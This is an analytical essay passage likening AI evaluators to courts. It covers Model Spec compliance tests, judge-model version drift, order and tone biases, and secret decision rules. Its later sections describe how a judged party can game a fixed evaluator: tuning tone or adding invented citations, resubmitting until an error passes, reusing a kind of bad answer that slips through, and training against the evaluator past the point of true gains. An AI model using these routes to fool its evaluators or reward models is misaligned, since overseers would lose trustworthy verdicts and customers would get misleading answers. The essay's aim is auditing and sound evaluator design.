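OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot cover every case in advance and needs rulings to fill the gaps. The Spec includes worked examples of good and bad responses to difficult requests. Its preamble sets out the company's aims, and OpenAI wants readers to use it to resolve ambiguities, much as a court might look to a statute's purpose. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company plans to publish new versions regularly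 in a public repository.

The company's own tests use more detailed guidance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts that cover 225 important clauses. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric that explains what compliance means for that prompt. It gives a score from 1 to 7 with reasons, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

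The rubrics work like glosses. Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be enough on its own, but that the rubrics make the judge more accurate in practice. To check each rubric, people wrote and labelled sample responses, and the researchers compared the labels with the judge's verdicts. When they differed, staff investigated whether the rubric, the judge or the label was wrong.

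This review is the closest thing to an appeal in OpenAI's account, and it improves on the bare rules that He and colleagues tested. But it took place while the researchers were building the test, whereas a convicted defendant can appeal the verdict in his own case. The judge also scores each response five times, and the researchers take the median. This reduces random variation but probably won't correct a consistent misreading of a clause.

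An appeal court is also separate from the court it corrects, while here one company wrote the rules, trained the models and supplied the judge. *SpecEval* argues that a company's models should at least satisfy the company's own rules when its own model is the judge. Outsiders can test the models further because the documents are public. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable requirements and the Model Spec into 197, and tests models against them in longer, adversarial conversations.

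Precedent is harder to reproduce. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that training data do for an AI model what precedent does for a court, since both apply past decisions to new cases. The comparison explains where a judge's habits come from, but training data do not give notice as precedent does. A lawyer can look up a precedent, argue that it does not apply and advise a client before the client acts, but nobody can look up how training has taught a model to read "harm". That habit of interpretation therefore does not meet the requirement in *Bouie* that law be "expressed" in advance.

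The reasons GPT-5 Thinking generates for a score have a similar limitation. They may help a researcher find a mistake, but Guo and Wolfe describe no step that makes the judge follow those reasons in the next case. The worked examples and rubrics come closer to precedent, because people chose them and the judge receives them every time.

OpenAI's tests also apply new rules to old models. GPT-4o complied with 72 per cent of the prompts and GPT-5 Thinking with 89 per cent. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that some of the difference arises because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models. Nobody is punished for a low score, so the practice does not raise the problem of fair warning that troubled the Court in *Bouie*, but it does make the older models look somewhat less obedient than they were.

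## What can still sway an AI evaluator once its rules are fixed

A company can avoid judging old conduct by new rules if it fixes the rules first, but its evaluator's verdicts can still change. Suppose a retailer uses an outside supplier's AI model to answer customers' questions about refunds, and an AI evaluator approves or blocks each answer. On 1 March the retailer publishes a rule that answers must not mislead customers, and it never changes the wording. In April the evaluator starts blocking answers of a kind it used to approve. This can happen because a verdict depends on four things besides the rule's text.

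| What the retailer could freeze | Counterpart in court | Who could change it after the conduct | What freezing it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: the written rules | Statute | Whoever writes the specification | New duties for old conduct |
| Gloss: worked examples, rubrics and past rulings | Precedent | Staff who write the examples or choose which rulings the evaluator sees | Old words with a new meaning, like "entry" in *Bouie* |
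| Model: the version that reads the rules | Judge | The model's provider, or a retailer that switches models | A new reader with different habits |
| Procedure: the prompt, random sampling, order of the material, vote-counting and tie-breaking | Rules of court | Whoever runs the evaluator | Rerunning or recounting until the result suits someone |
| Record: the answer under judgment and whatever comes with it | Evidence | Whoever submits or stores it | Edits after submission |

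In the Turkish ByLock cases, the courts accepted less and less as proof even though neither the statute's text nor its judicial interpretation changed, which showed that fixing both is not enough.

The retailer can freeze the text, gloss, model and procedure before anyone acts, but not the record, because the supplier's model has not yet written the answers that the evaluator will judge. The retailer can only lock each answer once it arrives, and by then the party that wants approval has already chosen the answer's length, tone and sources.

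### A new model reading the same rules

The best evidence on how changing the model affects its verdicts comes from academic peer review. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave twenty AI models papers still under review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, along with its official review form. On 183 random papers, the share that Anthropic's Claude Opus would accept fell by 52 percentage points between version 4.6, released in February 2026, and version 5.5, released in September. Two versions of Google's Gemini differed by 53 points on 60 papers.

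On a smaller sample, five successive versions of Opus accepted 82, 46, 54, 17 and 12 per cent of the papers. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31 per cent of their reviews. When Guo reran the oldest and newest versions, each changed its verdict on only one paper, so chance explains very little of the gap between them.

Guo also told the models that about 30 per cent of submissions succeed and that they should rate papers accordingly. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92 per cent, and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12 per cent. The added guidance worked much like a gloss and left the two versions further apart.

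The newer version may have been at least as good a reviewer as the older one. It listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version, and a third AI model rated more than 80 per cent of the weaknesses in each set as supported by the papers. The two versions also ranked papers fairly similarly. Still, an author who relied on the older version's standard would have had little warning of the newer version's standard.

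A newer version of a model can be a more lenient judge than the one it replaces. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three families of open-weight models score research proposals, changing only the model version and keeping the prompt and rubric the same. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma seemed stricter, but the evidence was weak. The newer Mistral-Small gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each one. Switching to it changed 59 per cent of the proposals selected as the top 30 per cent.

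They describe a judge's score for an object *x* as:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

*z* stands for how well the object does on each criterion, *w* for the weight of each criterion, *b* for a general tendency towards high or low scores, and *g* for the step that turns the total into a score. If only *b* changes, all the totals move together and the operator can convert old scores into new ones. If *w* changes, some objects change rank, so the operator has to score them again. If *g* becomes nearly flat, as it did for Mistral-Small, the scores no longer separate good work from bad, and the operator should not use the new judge for that task. Moving the pass mark after a model change corrects only for a change in *b*.

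An operator can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but a hosted model runs on its provider's servers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that several model names are aliases that a provider can switch to a different model. Its researchers sent each judge the same 12 essays at intervals to check for changes. Partway through the study, one judge refused all 12 because the provider had restricted access to it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked hosted GPT models on identical scientific predictions for 18 months and found that one update sharply changed the size of the errors within a day.

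### How the operator asks the question

The same model can give different verdicts on the same record if the operator changes the procedure. An AI judge usually writes a short explanation and then names the better of two answers. To save money, some operators skip the explanation and take the verdict the model is most likely to start its response with. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared the two methods on 924 pairs of answers where the judge had not committed to a verdict at the start. Swapping the order of the answers changed 89.7 per cent of the verdicts under the quick method and 47.5 per cent under the full one. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the methods in most of their tests, so an operator who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

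Order also affects how AI models judge legal disputes. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), other models argued the two sides. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the judge.

When an AI evaluator reports probabilities, a fairly simple remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of either position but doubles the number of queries. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this on eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. They also found that three of the eight always chose the first answer when the two were exactly level. An operator who has fixed the rules but not the tie-break can therefore still decide close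 cases by choosing which answer to show first.

### What the judged party brings

Lukassen and colleagues also measured how far irrelevant features of the record sway ordinary AI judges. Each judge compared two answers, one known to be better. The researchers then changed one feature, such as the tone, and counted how many verdicts changed. To get the judge's score, they subtracted the number that changed when they asked the same question twice. If a judge changes 4 verdicts in 100 on a repeat and 39 when one answer sounds angry, its score is 35.

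| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| A note says most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| One answer takes on an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| The better answer gains an invented citation | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| The better answer gains padding | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| The worse answer gains padding | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |

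The order of the answers hardly affects the 2026 judges in this test, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Tone and citations affect them at least as much as they affected the older models, but mostly count against an answer. The newer judges penalise padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. The prompt told every judge to ignore answer length, so the written instruction did not fully control the verdict.

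Some of these reactions may be sensible. An older AI model rewrote the answers in each tone and may have made them less clear as well as angrier or sadder. A judge may also be right to mark down an answer for an invented source, and the researchers did not test real sources.

For the retailer, who controls a feature matters more than whether the evaluator's reaction to it is sensible. The supplier decides whether its model writes curtly or cheerfully and whether it cites anything, and can adjust both once it learns what the evaluator approves. Lawyers do the same when they write for a particular judge. People can also deliberately try to manipulate an evaluator, and they have more time to learn how if the model is frozen.

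An evaluator's stated reasons may not reveal what swayed it. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers attached false labels to answers. The judges, GPT-4o and a Gemini model, tended to prefer an answer labelled as an expert's work or dated 2025 instead of 1950, but their explanations never mentioned the labels.

Removing labels does not always help, because a model may retain information about the work from its training. Guo removed author names from the papers, but Opus 4.6 still accepted all 11 already-decided papers that it marked as recognised, when 5 acceptances were expected. The sample is small, but it suggests that information nobody submitted can affect an AI judge's decisions.

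### Ten tries or a hundred

A supplier whose answer fails can usually change it and try again. Suppose that the retailer has frozen everything it can and that the evaluator wrongly passes 2 per cent of bad answers. If the errors are independent, all *n* bad answers fail with probability 0.98ⁿ, so at least one passes with probability:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance that the evaluator makes at least one mistake is 18 per cent over 10 tries and 87 per cent over 100. The supplier needs only one mistake, so repeated tries improve its odds even though the evaluator does not become less accurate.

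In practice the errors are probably not independent. Ten versions of the same misleading answer resemble one another, and an evaluator that catches one will probably catch the rest. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for correlated errors on a panel of judges, which also works for repeated tries. It treats the pass rate as varying from one kind of bad answer to another, following a beta distribution with mean *p* and correlation *ρ*:

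α = ps, β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

The chance that all *n* tries fail is then the product of (β + *i*)/(α + β + *i*) for *i* from 0 to *n* − 1. The results for *p* = 2 per cent are as follows.

| Correlation | At least one pass in 10 tries | At least one pass in 100 tries | Next try passes after the first has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 87% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 37% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 10% | 51% |
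| 1 | 2% | 2% | 100% |

When errors are correlated, a supplier therefore gains less from blind repetition but learns more from each success. Getting one bad answer through would be luck if errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.5, it means the supplier has found a kind of bad answer that will pass about half the time. The supplier can keep using that kind of answer as long as the model stays frozen.

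Adding more judges also helps less when their errors are correlated. If three judges each wrongly pass 2 per cent of bad answers and their errors are independent, a majority of them will wrongly pass only 0.12 per cent. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 1.7 per cent, little better than one judge. *When the Judge Changes* likewise found that a panel's size mattered less than how much its members' mistakes overlapped.

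The retailer can do more by limiting the number of tries and recording every failure. An approval on the hundredth attempt is much weaker evidence than one on the first, but nobody can tell them apart if the supplier reports only the approval.

### Training against a fixed evaluator

A developer that trains a model to score well with an evaluator makes far more than a hundred tries and changes the model in response to the results. Researchers have studied this most closely with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which higher scores from the evaluator go with worse results by the true standard.

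The standard experiment is Gao and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model instead of people to label the training data for other reward models. They then optimised against those imperfect copies and scored the results with the gold-standard model. They used both reinforcement learning and "best-of-n" sampling, which produces several answers and keeps the one the copy scores highest. Under both methods, the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

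For reinforcement learning, the curve has this form:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

*R* is the gain in true quality, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model's outputs from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at ln d = α/β, where *d* is about 2.7 times as large. A fixed evaluator benefits the developer up to the peak, but further training lowers true quality even though the evaluator's scores keep improving.

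The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on people's preferences and found that the same curve fit their results, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

Light use of a fixed evaluator seems less dangerous than training on its verdicts. Zhang and Yang had models revise proposals over six rounds in response to a judge and found no moderate or large effect specific to that judge. The two results are compatible, because six rounds of revision with no change to the model's weights is much less optimization than full training. But a retailer that freezes its evaluator's model should know whether the supplier only reads the verdicts or also trains on them.

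### What freezing is good for

Some things should still be fixed in advance. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a blog post about research on automated decisions, uses the term "procedural regularity" for decisions made under a rule announced in advance and applied consistently. If the retailer can change the text, gloss, model or procedure at will, a supplier cannot tell whether the evaluator blocked an answer under the announced rule or under one the retailer adopted after seeing the answer.

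Freezing also lets an outsider check a disputed verdict. An auditor can run the same model with the same prompt on the same record, then change one thing, such as the tone, and see whether the result changes. Guo could compare the Opus versions only because both were still available. When an old model is likely to disappear, a complete log is the best substitute. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) logged every call to its judges, so others can recalculate the results without running the models again. However, a log cannot show what the judge would have decided on a different record.

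A frozen model keeps its mistakes, so the retailer will eventually want to replace it. Zhang and Yang suggest first testing the replacement on a set of known cases, using about 200 calls to the models, to see whether its scores have shifted, changed order or stopped distinguishing good from bad. They set the test's thresholds after seeing some of their results, although it correctly diagnosed two later pairs of models. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses cases with fixed human labels in a similar way. Since those cases never change, a change in their scores must come from the judge.

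The retailer could then use the new model only for answers written after the switch and keep the old one for earlier answers. Under *Bouie*, courts likewise may apply an unforeseeable reading of a criminal statute only to later conduct.

### Where the comparison with due process fails

The Due Process Clause binds states, so it would not apply to a private retailer. It also has two shortcomings as a model for the retailer's own policy.

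Due process protects the accused only from harsher readings. Suppliers seeking approval and developers hoping to have a new AI system declared safe do not object to more lenient ones. The newer Qwen judge's leniency would have pleased almost everyone who submitted work to it. Customers who receive misleading answers have reason to complain, but they do not take part in the evaluation. In criminal law, convicting an innocent person is usually worse than acquitting a guilty one, but in a safety test, wrongly approving a dangerous system may well be worse than wrongly rejecting a safe one. An operator therefore has to guard against unannounced leniency as carefully as against unannounced strictness.

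The other difficulty is that one model may judge millions of outputs. If it wrongly passes 2 per cent of a million bad ones, 20,000 get through, whereas a court that misreads a statute affects one defendant at first, and an appeal may correct the error before others rely on it. An update to the model can also change the standard for all later outputs at once, which makes it more like new legislation than a judgment. Courts have to wait for a case, as the majority in *Rogers* pointed out, but the operator of an evaluator can choose when to change models and can check in advance which suppliers the change would hurt.

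An operator can have an AI evaluator decide the same thousand cases again in an afternoon, with the parties in a different order. Nobody can ask that of a human judge, so the operator has less excuse for not knowing how the evaluator behaves.

### One rule for the public and another for the judge

If the retailer publishes everything the evaluator will look at, the supplier has fair warning, but it can also write answers that satisfy the evaluator while misleading customers. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen considers a similar problem in criminal law in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). He separates rules for how the public should behave from rules for how officials should decide. "Do not steal" is a conduct rule, and "punish thieves" is a decision rule.

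Dan-Cohen imagined a society with "acoustic separation", in which the public and officials live in soundproof rooms and each group hears only its own rules. His main example is duress, the defence for someone who commits a crime because of a threat. Publicising the defence may encourage people to give in to threats, but abolishing it would punish people for yielding to pressure that most of us could not withstand. In the imaginary society, the public hears only that the act is forbidden, while judges hear that they should excuse anyone who acted under duress. Dan-Cohen argued that real legal systems achieve some of this separation, though he did not claim that they should.

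The retailer could similarly publish a rule against promising refunds after 30 days, but privately instruct the evaluator to allow such promises to recently bereaved customers. If the exception were public, the supplier's model might start describing doubtful cases as bereavements. Singer's reply to Dan-Cohen, *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law* (1986), likewise explains that people may feign the circumstances of an exception once they know about it.

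A secret instruction to be lenient does little harm to fair warning because, as Dan-Cohen noted, nobody is likely to complain that an expected punishment never came. But an instruction to block any answer that mentions a competitor does more harm, because the supplier, like the students in *Bouie*, has no way of knowing from the published rule what is forbidden.

Singer objected to the whole approach. He pointed out that the separation ends as soon as a court publishes its decision rule, and he thought a system that relied on keeping people uninformed was unjust. He compared it to the Soviet law against "parasitism", which was so vague that it could deter people from many acts it might not cover. An evaluator's vague public rule could similarly deter a supplier, whose model might refuse to discuss refunds at all.

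Separation is also harder to maintain with an AI evaluator than with a court. Dan-Cohen acknowledged in a footnote that people might guess the decision rules from the pattern of outcomes. A supplier that can submit a hundred variations of an answer can learn a lot about the rules this way. If it trains its model on the verdicts, it doesn't need to understand the hidden rules, because training will push the model towards whatever passes.

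The retailer can reduce gaming without hiding its standard. A driving examiner publishes what candidates must be able to do but not the route of each test. Similarly, the retailer can publish its rules, its gloss and the grounds on which the evaluator may block an answer, but keep its test questions secret and change them often. *Accountable Algorithms* describes how cryptography can prove that an operator followed a fixed rule without revealing all of it. For example, the retailer could publish a digital fingerprint of a secret instruction on 1 March, and an auditor could later check that the instruction still matches. That would show that nobody rewrote the instruction after seeing the supplier's answers, but the fingerprint would not have told the supplier in March what the instruction said.
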